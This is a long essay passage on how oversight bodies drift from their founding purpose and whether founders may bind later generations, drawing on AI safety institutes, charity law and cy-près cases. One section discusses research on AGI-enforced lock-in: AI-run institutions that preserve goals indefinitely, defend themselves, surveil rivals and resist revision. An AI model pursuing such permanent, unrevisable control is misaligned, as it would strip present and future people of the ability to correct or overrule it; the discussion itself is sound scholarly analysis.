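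Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) why lawmakers often can't reverse officials' decisions. Suppose the lower house wants the Licensing Board's threshold at 10²⁴ operations, the upper house wants 10²⁵ and the president wants 10²⁷. They compromise on 10²⁶ and let the Board adjust it. If officials then raise it to 10²⁷, both houses will want to lower it again, but the president will veto their bill. If officials instead lower it to 10²⁴, the lower house will block any attempt to raise it. Unless the houses can override a veto, the Board can set the threshold anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, because only a move outside that range would unite all three against it.

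Their remedy is to build the bargain into the agency's procedures. Duties to consult, burdens of proof and rights to sue can give the law's original supporters a lasting advantage and warn legislators before a decision is final. In a commentary published the same year, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out that if today's legislators can easily steer an agency, their successors can just as easily steer it towards different ends. Long terms and an independent income protect the agency from those successors, but also leave its officials freer to please themselves. An annual budget vote would expose the Licensing Board to a hostile legislature, while relying on fees would expose it to the developers.

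Successors cause drift only when they leave the stated purpose in place and work through budgets, appointments and reporting lines.

### The British and American institutes

The UK and the US both created AI safety institutes in 2023 and renamed them in 2025 under new governments. Officials didn't initiate the change in either country, so if the institutes drifted, the drift was coalitional, meaning that it came from a change in who held political power.

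The founding document of Britain's AI Safety Institute gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The document covered both safety and security, and listed four subjects for early tests: misuse, harms to society such as biased outputs, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and closer work with defence scientists, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". He justified the new name by saying that it fitted the institute's focus on serious risks, and that public confidence would help AI spread through the economy.

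Critics didn't believe him. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told The Independent he was alarmed (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the defence partnership as a turn towards using advanced AI in national security, where it thinks such systems are themselves dangerous.

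Part of the change was only in vocabulary. In 2023 the government defined AI security narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack, and counted harm from misuse under safety. By 2025 ministers were calling misuse a security risk. But the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus "from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025). The founding document doesn't support this claim, since it gave safety equal standing and included discrimination among the subjects to test.

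The institute's later work supports Kyle better than his critics might have expected. The AI Security Institute lists safeguards, alignment and control among its research subjects, and it has published a large study of how AI models persuade people, a topic the 2023 document had placed under harms to society. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also wrote that present safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This warning is close to the one the founders wanted. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding the institute.

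The American changes went deeper. The original institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine models before release, and had drafted guidelines on risks such as biological weapons, according to *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But it would also serve as the industry's main contact in government, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help secure American dominance of AI standards. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a move from long-term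 risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

In 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name follows President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", described in Hendrix (2026), *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* In November an Associated Press report carried by ABC News said that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It also said, citing two former officials who would not give their names, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

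| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original work | Tests for misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control | Tests before release by agreement with companies; guidelines on risk |
| Changes in 2025 | Adds criminal misuse; drops bias and free speech | Adds industry liaison, foreign AI and American dominance of standards |
| Resources in 2026 | Over 100 technical staff; about eight times the American budget | $10 million a year; no permanent director |
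| Place in government, late 2026 | Cabinet Office | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House |
| Publication, late 2026 | Continues | Stopped |

Both bodies have moved closer to the head of government. Britain's AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office. It used to belong to the technology department, which Burnham merged with the business department in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS*, 2026). Closeness to power is therefore weak evidence of drift by itself. Publication is better evidence, because the public has seen the British institute's unwelcome conclusions, but nobody outside government can tell whether the American centre has reached any.

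Neither body has much legal protection. British ministers set up their institute with a policy paper and redirected it with a press release. In June 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill to put the American centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder to change the centre's direction again, even to return it to its earlier one.

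### The March of Dimes changes its goal openly

The March of Dimes, an American charity, changed its purpose far more than either institute did, but without drifting. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. It paid for patients' care and for Jonas Salk's vaccine, which scientists declared safe and effective in 1955. By then the charity had thousands of local chapters and was good at raising money, but polio was disappearing.

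The sociologist David Sills studied volunteers at the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis around the time the polio vaccine arrived. In *The Volunteers* (1957) he distinguished goal displacement from goal succession, in which an organisation takes up a new aim because it has achieved its old one or can no longer pursue it. He expected the Foundation to find another cause because many volunteers already saw it as more than a campaign against polio. In 1958 its leaders announced that it would also work on birth defects and arthritis, and birth defects later became its main cause.

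The leaders were probably acting partly to save their jobs. But they had largely achieved the old goal, and they told the public about the new one. The charity also depended on small donations that people had to decide to give again each year, so anyone who cared only about polio could stop. The Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s, is a contrasting case. After Social Security took away most of its reason to exist, its clubs turned to social evenings and selling vitamins, as Sheldon Messinger described in 1955.

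An oversight body can't copy all of the charity's method. Developers who must hold a licence can't withdraw their consent the way donors can, so a Licensing Board that had finished its task would need the legislature's permission to start another.

### A test for drift

To separate drift from legitimate adaptation, an outsider can first ask who decided on a change, whether they had the authority, and where they recorded it. If nobody can produce a decision, the body has drifted, even if the result is good. If there is a decision, the body should name a fact that has changed, explain how the new practice serves the original purpose better, and state what evidence would lead it to reverse the decision. An authorized decision without that link to the original purpose is an open change of purpose, and people can debate it as one.

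By this test, dropping the study of bias from the British institute's work was an open narrowing. A minister announced it, but he cited no evidence that biased systems had become less harmful, and his assurance that the work wouldn't change made the decision harder to debate. Much of Lutnick's reform was an open change of purpose, since resisting foreign regulation isn't a way of testing models for danger. What happened afterwards at the American centre is better evidence of drift. Congress had to ask why the reports had stopped, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

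Some decisions, particularly those about weapons, have to stay secret for a while, and a legislative committee could hold the record of them. Clever officials can find a respectable reason for almost any single step, so the test has to cover the total change since the founding as well as the latest step. If the Licensing Board raised its threshold by a quarter every year, the threshold would be more than nine times the original after ten years, and the Board should have to justify the whole increase against the statute of 2026.

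## The dead-hand objection: may founders bind later generations?

Measuring a body against its founding statute makes sense only if people living decades later still have some obligation to follow it. Since the eighteenth century, critics of old endowments have denied that any such obligation exists. Lawyers use "the dead hand" to mean the control that dead people still have over property and institutions. Critics object that founders can't foresee how circumstances will change, and can't revise their instructions once they are dead. They add that land, money and political authority belong to the living, and conclude that a purpose meant to last for ever should give way when it no longer suits living people.

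The claims about change and foresight concern prudence, and a founder who accepts them can give someone the power to revise her rules. The claim about ownership goes further, because if the living owe the dead nothing, even a wise and useful purpose has no authority of its own.

### Turgot on ignorance, lost zeal and leper hospitals

Turgot, an economist who later ran Louis XVI's finances, made the classic prudential case in *Foundation*, a 1757 article for Diderot's *Encyclopédie*. He doubted that founders know enough to do good even when they mean well. One of his examples was the refuges for repentant women, which admitted only those who could prove they had led a debauched life. The rule kept other people from using up the money, but the refuges did nothing about the causes of the problem. He also blamed free food and hospital care for the poverty of Spain and parts of Italy, where charity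 was most generous. That evidence is weak, because poverty may have attracted the charity.

He thought even a well-designed foundation could not keep its founder's zeal alive. A visitor entering a hospital ward for the first time feels horror and pity, while the staff, who see it every day, hand out food and medicine mechanically. Their income is guaranteed, so they don't have to earn it. Inspectors don't help much, because they also grow idle or take a share of the proceeds, so "supervisors themselves would need to be supervised". An AI oversight body is an inspectorate, so this argument applies to it more directly than to a hospital.

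Turgot noticed that money also loses value. A donor might have left a charity a pound a year when a pound meant twelve ounces of silver. By 1757 a pound contained less than one seventy-third as much silver, and silver bought only a third as much as it had before Europeans reached America, so the gift was worth less than half a per cent of its original value. Turgot wrote that hospitals in this position removed beds but kept their chaplains. If training efficiency tripled every year, the Licensing Board's threshold would erode as much in five years as the pound had in centuries.

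Turgot's last argument is that a foundation that never changes will outlive the need for it, even if its staff stay diligent and its money keeps its value. Europe was full of leper hospitals although leprosy had almost vanished. They survived because some people lived off them, and because governments were slow to notice that they were useless and even slower to agree on what to do with the property. Preventing drift therefore does not prevent obsolescence. Turgot concluded that the state may redirect or suppress any foundation. He preferred voluntary subscriptions, which donors can stop when the need ends or the managers misuse the money.

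### Jefferson's nineteen years

Turgot let the state overrule founders because doing so was useful, but Thomas Jefferson thought founders had never had the right to bind their successors. His letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, begins from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and take its produce without owning it. Jefferson argued that if one generation could borrow against the harvests of the next, the land would belong to the dead.

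He then worked out how long a generation's decisions could last, starting with an imagined group of people who all turn 21 on the same day and die 34 years later. They could borrow for 34 years at the start, for 33 a year later, and for one year at age 54. Real generations overlap, so he turned to a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon and calculated what a society with 23,994 births a year would look like. It would always contain 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Because the population stays the same size, that is also when people who came of age after a decision begin to outnumber those who could have taken part in it. No debt, law or constitution, he concluded, could rightfully bind anyone for longer. He applied the same limit to property given in perpetuity to churches,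 hospitals and colleges.

Jefferson argued that a power of repeal does not give later generations all the freedom they need, because factions take over councils, bribery corrupts representatives, and every bill meets obstacles. If these problems prevent repeal, a law is much the same as a perpetual one. The Licensing Board's divided legislature, which could not agree to reverse its own officials, illustrates his point.

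The principle was a cliché by 1789, according to *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Sloan 1993), but the arithmetic sets a definite time limit, which depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to about 82, half of today's adults would still be alive in thirty years, so the Board's statute of 2026 would lapse around 2056 rather than in 2045.

### Mill, Hobhouse and a fixed term for founders

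English reformers were mostly attacking charity law. As late as 1859, Sir John Romilly, one of the country's most senior judges, said his court would not modernise even a charitable trust of the "most useless description", according to History Today's *Good for Nothing*.

John Stuart Mill had already suggested in *Corporation and Church Property* (1833) that a founder's directions should hold for his lifetime and for as long afterwards as a prudent person can see ahead. He thought the state should then be free to put the property to better use, as long as it protected people who already held posts for life. Unlike Jefferson's limit, Mill's depends on foresight, so it would be shorter for founders working in a fast-changing field. Mill still wanted endowments, unlike Turgot, because people who lack education may not know to ask for it and so won't pay for it.

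The barrister Arthur Hobhouse argued in *The dead hand* (1880) that the public should be free to refuse a gift, and that every endowment should have a living owner who could manage it for present needs. As a Charity Commissioner he had found that most people wouldn't discuss reform because they thought it irreverent towards founders. In an 1871 letter, printed in the *Memoir of Lord Hobhouse*, he explained that he had attacked this reverence to get the law changed, while still applying the old law every day. Officials of the Licensing Board who thought a threshold useless could likewise argue for changing it while continuing to apply it.

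His allies disagreed about how long a founder's control should last. Robert Lowe, who became chancellor of the exchequer in 1868, would have let the state revise any charity after 21 years without any regard to the founder's will. Lord Lyttelton accepted control "for a reasonable term" but called its length "a question of discretion and degree", as The Spectator reported in 1874. Others feared that donors would stop giving if the state could redirect their gifts. The Spectator replied in 1880 that the Reformation had begun with wholesale attacks on endowments and ended with many new ones.

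The reformers got to test their ideas on old schools. After hearing how some of these schools spent their money, Parliament created an Endowed Schools Commission in 1869, with Hobhouse as one of its three members. According to the *Memoir of Lord Hobhouse*, the master of one school kept two carriages in the boarders' dining room and had turned the large dormitory into a billiard room.

The Commission's hardest fight was over Emanuel Hospital in Westminster, a charity nearly 300 years old. The City of London's Lord Mayor and aldermen ran it as an almshouse for some twenty old people and a school for about sixty children nominated by members of the City Corporation. The commissioners proposed to merge it with three other charities and open three schools for 300 pupils each. The schools would charge fees but also offer scholarships, a third of them for the best boys from primary schools. The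 Corporation replied that spending money meant for the destitute on higher education would be a breach of trust. Lord Salisbury accused the commissioners of diverting the money of the poor to the middle class, and in 1871 the House of Lords rejected the scheme by eight votes. An amended version passed the Commons two years later.

Loyalty to the foundress suited the Corporation, which stood to lose its right to choose the pupils. But Salisbury also had a point, because many destitute children would not have won scholarships. The principle that property belongs to the living could not settle the dispute, since the aldermen, the middle-class parents and the destitute children were all alive. A founder's wording can protect the weakest living people from the others. The Spectator took a middle position in 1894, arguing that reformers should redirect an old gift only to what the donor would probably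 favour today, but it admitted that this is hard to know.

### Debts to the dead, and binding oneself

The best early reply to Jefferson came from Madison, the recipient of his letter. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison disputed the idea that each generation starts free of obligations to earlier ones. He wrote that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements can repay the dead only by carrying out the wishes attached to those improvements. Some debts also benefit the unborn. A war against a conqueror may cost more than one generation can repay, but it spares later generations the evils of conquest. Madison's test was whether the burdens handed down exceed the benefits. His argument answers Jefferson's claim that the dead have no rights, but it doesn't justify binding a leper hospital to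 its founder's wishes when there are no lepers left and the gift no longer benefits anyone.

Madison also thought automatic expiry was dangerous. If property laws lapsed every 19 years, people would fight over their renewal, and land would lose value as the date approached. Jefferson had distrusted repeal because obstacles in the legislature could block it, but the same obstacles could block renewal. Sunset clauses, which end a law unless legislators renew it, therefore favour whoever gains from the law's expiry. Developers would need both houses and the president to repeal the Licensing Board's statute, but if it had a sunset clause, they would need only one house to refuse a renewal bill.

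He relied on tacit assent instead of expiry, the idea that people accept an established law if they don't object to it. He argued that even majority rule depends on this, since people coming of age have never agreed to let the majority decide. Jefferson's 19-year limit also depends on it, because thousands of people turn 21 before the 19 years are up and are bound by decisions they had no part in.

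Modern writers have defended old constraints as precommitment, a decision by which people limit their own later choices. Jon Elster's example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is Ulysses, who has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A legislature might likewise create the Licensing Board in a calm year because it expects that in some later year it will want to abandon all limits to keep up with a rival country. But Elster had second thoughts about applying the idea to constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he accepted that framers usually bind other people, and may want to. Jefferson's arithmetic suggests that the comparison holds for only the first couple of decades, after which most of the people under the rule could not have had a say in it.

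Stephen Holmes defended binding later generations on grounds that don't depend on who made the rules. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), he compared constitutional rules to grammar, which restricts what speakers can say but also lets them communicate. A generation that inherits working elections and courts doesn't have to spend time designing them, so it can govern itself better than if it started over. This argument works well for rules about how to make decisions but much less well for rules that fix a particular decision, and a licensing threshold of 10²⁶ operations is closer to the second kind.

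Rob Reich's *Just Giving* (2018) challenges the view that resources should always follow present demand. Politicians face the next election and companies need paying customers, so both neglect projects that may take decades to succeed. A foundation answers to neither voters nor customers. Reich sees this as a democratic problem, but also as the reason a foundation can run long, risky social experiments, which a government can adopt if they work. Mill held a similar view by 1869. The Spectator reported that he wanted the state to leave a donor's educational experiment alone, however eccentric, until it had been given a fair trial, because officials would otherwise judge it by average opinion.

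An experiment ends when its results are in, so Reich's argument is a better case for letting an institution last a long time than for letting it last forever. The argument also suits some oversight bodies better than others. A privately endowed institute that tests models can try a method for twenty years without anyone else having to follow it, but developers have to comply with the Licensing Board, so people who think the Board is wrong must either change it or live under it.

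### When the purpose is to restrain a danger

Almost all the old critics' examples were bodies that handed out a benefit, such as alms, schooling or prayers. An oversight body exists to prevent harm, much of which might fall on people who are too young to vote or not yet born, so Jefferson's own principle of usufruct begins to favour the founders. Someone with a usufruct of an orchard may eat the fruit but not cut down the trees. Jefferson imagined a French king who borrowed from Genoa so that his own generation could "eat, drink, and be merry", paying nothing for 19 years and 12⅝ per cent a year for ever after. People who take the profits of a dangerous technology and leave the risk to their successors are making much the same bargain, and a rule that stops them protects a later generation from an earlier one. Madison's case for debts incurred to resist conquest rests on the same reasoning.

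The consequences of mistakes also differ. A government that closes a leper hospital too late wastes some rents, and if it closes one too early it can open another. If it abolishes a safeguard against catastrophe too early, it may have no chance to correct the mistake. Suppose that a year of unnecessary licensing does society one unit of harm, and a year without licences, if the danger is real, does a thousand. The Board would then be worth keeping unless the chance that the danger remains fell below about one in a thousand.

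But those numbers are invented, and the first may be far too low. If licensing delays medicines or cheap energy, people die because of each needless year of it. A restraining body also imposes on the living in a way that an endowment doesn't. The trustees of a useless almshouse waste only their own funds, while the Board stops people who never agreed to it from doing what they want with their own machines. Jefferson said that people as well as property belong to the living, so on his view coercion by the dead should be harder to justify than waste.

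Dangers are no more permanent than needs. Leprosy was a danger as well as an affliction, and the hospitals built for it outlasted it. A body that restrains others may be even harder to close than a hospital, because catastrophes are absent both when a safeguard works perfectly and when nobody needs it. After twenty years without a catastrophe, the Board's staff will credit the licences, and the developers will say there was never a threat.

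The objection is weaker for a body of this kind, but mostly when applied to its purpose. Even if they didn't write the statute, the living have reason to keep protecting their successors from catastrophe and to want strong evidence before they stop. That doesn't give the founders' methods any extra authority. Founders who fear a technology they barely understand can probably foresee less of its future than someone endowing a school can foresee of education's, and under Mill's standard their technical rules would last only a few years.

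### If an AI could keep an institution to its goals

Turgot thought that every institution eventually loses its original spirit. He meant this as a criticism, but this loss also limited the harm a bad founder could do, since later staff would stop caring and later governments would eventually take the property. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could remove this limit. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

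An institution would first have to preserve its goals. A written charter leaves gaps, but an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases could be stored and asked later what they would have thought. Copying errors are easy to control. If three copies each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error at a given point, a majority vote among them will be wrong there about three times in a million.

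The institution would also need staff who kept wanting what the founders wanted. The proposal is to use AI systems for all the work, which depends on solving alignment, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has done this. Aligned AI systems would lack the ambitions and friendships that pull human officials away from their task. They might still change as they learned, so for important decisions the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original system, brief it on the facts, and follow its judgment. To guard against a biased briefing, it could start several copies, brief each one differently, and have them debate and vote.

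Going back to the original would keep small losses from compounding across generations of officials, and Turgot's endless chain of supervisors would stop at the founding system. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, later restated this idea in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. People would align an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AGI in many places, and periodically reload the original to check its successors.

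Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and let it defend itself, and that it could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid and those about alignment and drift less certain. They discuss whether such an institution is feasible, but say little about whether anyone would choose it.

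The usual objection is that later events overwhelm the effects of early choices. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* accepts that an answer has to identify effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse, so permanence alone isn't enough. The restatement of the AGI argument doesn't express much confidence that events of this kind will happen, but it treats them as likely enough to be worth preparing for.

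Intelligent institutions might also reason their way to similar values wherever they started, in which case the founders' goals would make little difference. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that an institution could prevent this by refusing to think about certain questions. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy, or even in technology, so that nothing came up that its founders hadn't provided for. This would prevent drift, but it would also force the institution to become obsolete.

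An ordinary regulator without military power could face a small version of the problem if the legislature handed the Licensing Board's decisions to an AI system that followed the statute exactly. Developers couldn't win the system over with friendship or job offers. But it would also keep requiring licences for runs above 10²⁶ operations in 2060, when that threshold had become meaningless, and no official would be there to object. A system told to serve the statute's purpose would do better, but its designers would first have to decide how broadly to interpret that purpose.

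AI enforcement would also undermine two of the replies to Jefferson. Madison could infer consent from silence only because people were able to object, and silence means little under an institution that watches for opposition and suppresses it. Ulysses could count on his sailors to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens, but AI enforcers might never release later generations. Jefferson's own calculation could fail too, because he measured the life of a law by the deaths of the people who made it. Holden Karnofsky pointed out in *Weak point in most important century* that digital people need not age or die, so a law passed by a majority of them could stand for ever under Jefferson's formula.

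The goal would therefore have to include a right of revision from the start, since nobody could count on forcing one in later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest something similar, that it might be good for an institution to resist every change except those from endorsed sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It would be hard to keep the votes free from the influence of the institution they were meant to control. They add that lock-in could happen gradually. A government might make an institution stable for a few decades, then use what it had learned to extend that to a few centuries, and each extension could look modest compared with the one before it.

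## Cy-près: how courts redirect a purpose that has failed

For centuries, English and American judges have been able to revise a charity's purpose, whether or not its founder wanted them to. Under the doctrine of cy-près, a court can redirect a charitable gift to a purpose near the original when the original has failed. The name is short for the Norman French *cy près comme possible*, "as near as possible". The doctrine is a compromise between founders and critics of the dead hand, because it lets the living change a purpose, but usually only once it has failed, and the new purpose must stay fairly close to the original.

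A judge can apply cy-près only after finding, in order, that the trust is charitable, that the trustees can no longer carry out its purpose, and that the donor had a general charitable intent, meaning a wider aim behind the specific gift. *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* (Lopez, 2009) lists these as the traditional requirements. If they are met, the judge chooses a new purpose close to the old one. The trustees and the attorney general get a hearing, and the donor's heirs often appear as well, because the property may go to them if the judge refuses.

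The doctrine long had a bad reputation, partly because the English Crown used a similar power much less carefully. If a gift was charitable in nature but illegal, the Crown could override the donor's wishes entirely. It used this power to give a Christian chapel at a foundling hospital money that was meant for an assembly to read the Jewish law. American judges called the doctrine "odious" and "obnoxious", as Lopez records, and some states rejected it. Massachusetts kept the version used by courts but rejected the Crown's in a case about a will that left money to oppose slavery.

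### Jackson v. Phillips

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861. His will, reprinted with the court's opinion in Justia's *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*, gave $10,000 to nine trustees, among them William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, to pay for books, newspapers, speeches and lectures that would "create a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". It left the same trustees $2,000 for the benefit of fugitive slaves, and gave $5,000 to Phillips, Lucy Stone and Susan B. Anthony to secure laws giving women the vote and every other civil right that men had. Much of the rest of his estate was to pass to the two groups as his children and grandchildren died. One daughter's family argued that all these gifts were void.

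The executor asked the state's highest court what to do. The judges heard the case in March 1863, ordered the executor to bring in the attorney general, and heard it again in November 1865. While they were deliberating, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. They held a third hearing on how that affected the gifts, and Justice Gray delivered the court's decision in January 1867.

Gray first had to decide whether the gifts were charitable. The English statute of 1601 that guided judges mentioned the "relief or redemption of prisoners and captives", and he thought this covered slaves. The heirs objected that a gift to change people's minds about slavery was political. Gray agreed that a trust for political agitation couldn't be a charity, but he read this one as moral persuasion, which might lead slaveholders to free people voluntarily. He also upheld the fund for fugitives because the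 trustees could spend it lawfully, on food and medicine or on buying out slaveholders' claims, though he suspected that Jackson would gladly have seen it spent on breaking the law.

Gray gave the women's rights gift no such help. Its only object was to change the law, and he held that judges can't extend a charity's privileges to a plan for changing the laws they administer. He declined to say whether women should vote. He therefore held the gift void, and the share of the estate that would have followed it went to Jackson's heirs. Jackson's money continued to support a cause that had just succeeded, but not the women's rights campaign, which had another half-century to run.

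English law still denies charitable status to trusts whose main purpose is to change the law, though many American courts have relaxed the rule. A trust founded today to secure a treaty against superintelligence might well fail in England, but one founded to test AI models or teach the public about them would probably be valid.

Jackson had also told his trustees that they could spend the money "without any responsibility to any one". Gray called this instruction "simply void". He would not let a founder give a trust the permanence of a charity while exempting its trustees from public oversight.

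The remaining question was the effect of the Thirteenth Amendment. The heirs said that Jackson's aim had been "not to educate, feed, clothe or transport slaves; but to free them", and nothing remained to be done. Gray looked in the will for a wider aim. Jackson had hoped the trustees would become a permanent organisation and had set no end to their work, whereas he wanted the women's rights board to last only until women had equal rights. The gift for fugitives also suggested that he cared about how former slaves lived, not just about abolition.

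Gray's description of Jackson's purpose changed during the opinion. When he was deciding whether the gift was charitable, he wrote that its ultimate object was to end slavery in the United States. About thirty pages later, when he had to deal with the fact that slavery had already ended, he wrote that the ultimate object was "to better the condition of the African race in this country". The second description is plausible, but the gift survived because Gray described the purpose more broadly, and the heirs had a fair argument for keeping his first description.

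He relied on two older English gifts for freeing captives. Lady Mico left £1,000 in 1670 "to redeem poor slaves", without saying where. The fund had grown a hundredfold by 1827, and after Parliament abolished slavery in the colonies, a judge approved spending it on schools for former slaves there. Thomas Betton's will of 1723 left half the income of his estate to redeem British slaves in Turkey or Barbary, the coast of North Africa. For a century, trustees found hardly any to redeem. The judge who had sent Mico's money to the West Indies wouldn't send Betton's there too, because Betton had named Turkey and Barbary. Judges eventually gave the money to charity schools in England and Wales, so Betton's more precise wording led to a use further from his original purpose.

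The court asked John Codman, a master in chancery (an official who worked out details for the judges), to recommend new purposes for Jackson's money. Only $1,049.90 of the fugitives' fund remained, and Codman proposed spending it on poor people of African descent in and around Boston. The judges added a preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

Four of the seven trustees who had accepted the post wanted to give part of the larger fund to the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly that sold at most 3,000 copies and was by then campaigning for equal political rights and the impeachment of the president. The other three wanted all of it to go to the New England branch of the American Freedmen's Union Commission, which ran schools for freed people across the South. Codman chose the schools because he thought the aim nearest to freeing slaves was to educate them for self-government, and the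 judges accepted this.

His choice is open to question, since Jackson had named newspapers as a method and most of the trustees Jackson had picked favoured one. According to Counsel Stack's *Attorney General v. Garrison*, four trustees, including Jackson's brother, still wanted to spend no more than $5,000 on the schools after the decree, but the judges held unanimously that the money had to go to the schools. The people a founder trusted can tell a court what he would have wanted, but the court can overrule them.

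### Changing the methods and leaving the purpose alone

Courts have a milder power called deviation, which lets them change how trustees run a trust without changing what it is for. Under the 1959 Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American law quoted by Lopez, a court may let trustees depart from a term if it is impossible or illegal to follow, or if following it would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purposes because of circumstances the founder didn't foresee. Nobody has to prove a general charitable intent, because the purpose stays the same. Wyoming's statute, in FindLaw's *Modification or termination because of unanticipated circumstances or inability to administer trust*, also lets a judge change administrative terms that have become "impracticable or wasteful".

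A method can be hard to distinguish from a purpose. Gray described a fund that paid prizes for discoveries about heat and light published in America. When the prize scheme became impracticable, an earlier Massachusetts judge issued a single order that let the trustees invest the money differently, which was deviation, and spend surplus income on books, lectures and experiments, which looks more like cy-près.

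The recent English case *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General* (Lewison, 2023) concerned the National Fund, which Gaspard Farrer, a retired banker, started in 1927 with a gift of £500,000. The fund was meant to grow until it could pay off Britain's national debt. By 2020 it had grown to £512 million, but the debt had grown to more than £2 trillion, so the fund could have paid off only 0.026% of it. The attorney general argued that the purpose had always been to reduce the debt and that the long wait was a detail of timing. The trial judge disagreed and held that waiting until the fund could clear the whole debt was part of the purpose. That purpose had failed because the chance of the fund ever growing large enough was "vanishingly small", so he had to use cy-près.

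The Licensing Board's threshold of 10²⁶ operations raises the same issue. A court with power over the Board could lower the figure by deviation, on fairly modest evidence, if the figure is a method. If it is part of the purpose, the court would first have to find that the purpose had failed. Founders can prevent this argument by stating in one sentence which terms are administrative.

### From impossible to wasteful

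Early English judges rarely used cy-près, and did so mainly when a purpose had become impossible or a charity had more money than it could use. By 1867 Gray could say it was enough for the founder's scheme to become "impracticable". But he also insisted that judges had no right to alter the donor's directions for reasons of policy or convenience if trustees could still follow them.

The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many American states have enacted since 2000, goes further. Section 413, as it appears in the Montana Legislature's *Montana Code Annotated 2023* (2023), applies when a charitable purpose becomes "unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful". Susan Gary's *Restricted Charitable Gifts* explains that a fund to cure a disease has an impossible purpose once somebody finds the cure, and that a purpose may be wasteful if the endowment grows until it produces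 far more income than the work needs. The new word, "wasteful", still leaves room for dispute. In the Buck litigation, a Californian judge refused to redirect a fortune, finding it was not enough that the money could do more good elsewhere.

Lopez identifies two more changes. Under the old law, whoever wanted the money redirected had to prove that the donor had a general charitable intent. The code presumes that intent, and opponents must disprove it. The new purpose also no longer has to be "as near as possible" to the old one, only consistent with the donor's charitable purposes. Lopez thinks the law now gives too much weight to the public's interests, and he would instead presume that donors meant only what they specified. But Magallanes, in *Beyond Donor Intent*, finds that courts still rely on specific donor intent when they apply the doctrine, so the practical effect may be smaller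 than Lopez fears.

The code also gives donors some protection by letting them petition for cy-près while they are alive. The Kansas Judicial Council notes in its annotated draft of the code that this departs from the older rule. Donors can also name somebody to receive the property if the purpose fails. Under section 413, as printed in the Utah Legislature's *Cy pres*, such a clause can override the court's power even if the recipient isn't a charity, though the model code limits for how long.

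### The spirit of the gift

English judges were stricter than Gray for some time after 1867. In 1873 a judge had to redirect money meant to help people imprisoned for debt. He refused to let it pay for a school for convicts' children because he saw "no trace" of a wish to help children. The courts had become less strict by 1881, when the Court of Appeal considered Lady Campden's 1643 gift to Kensington. Half was for the poor and half for apprenticing poor boys. The village had since become a rich suburb, and land that once brought in £10 a year now brought in more than £2,000. The Charity Commissioners wanted to spend the money on hospitals, schools and evening classes as well as relief. The judges agreed, and one said that following the letter of the gift would defeat its spirit.

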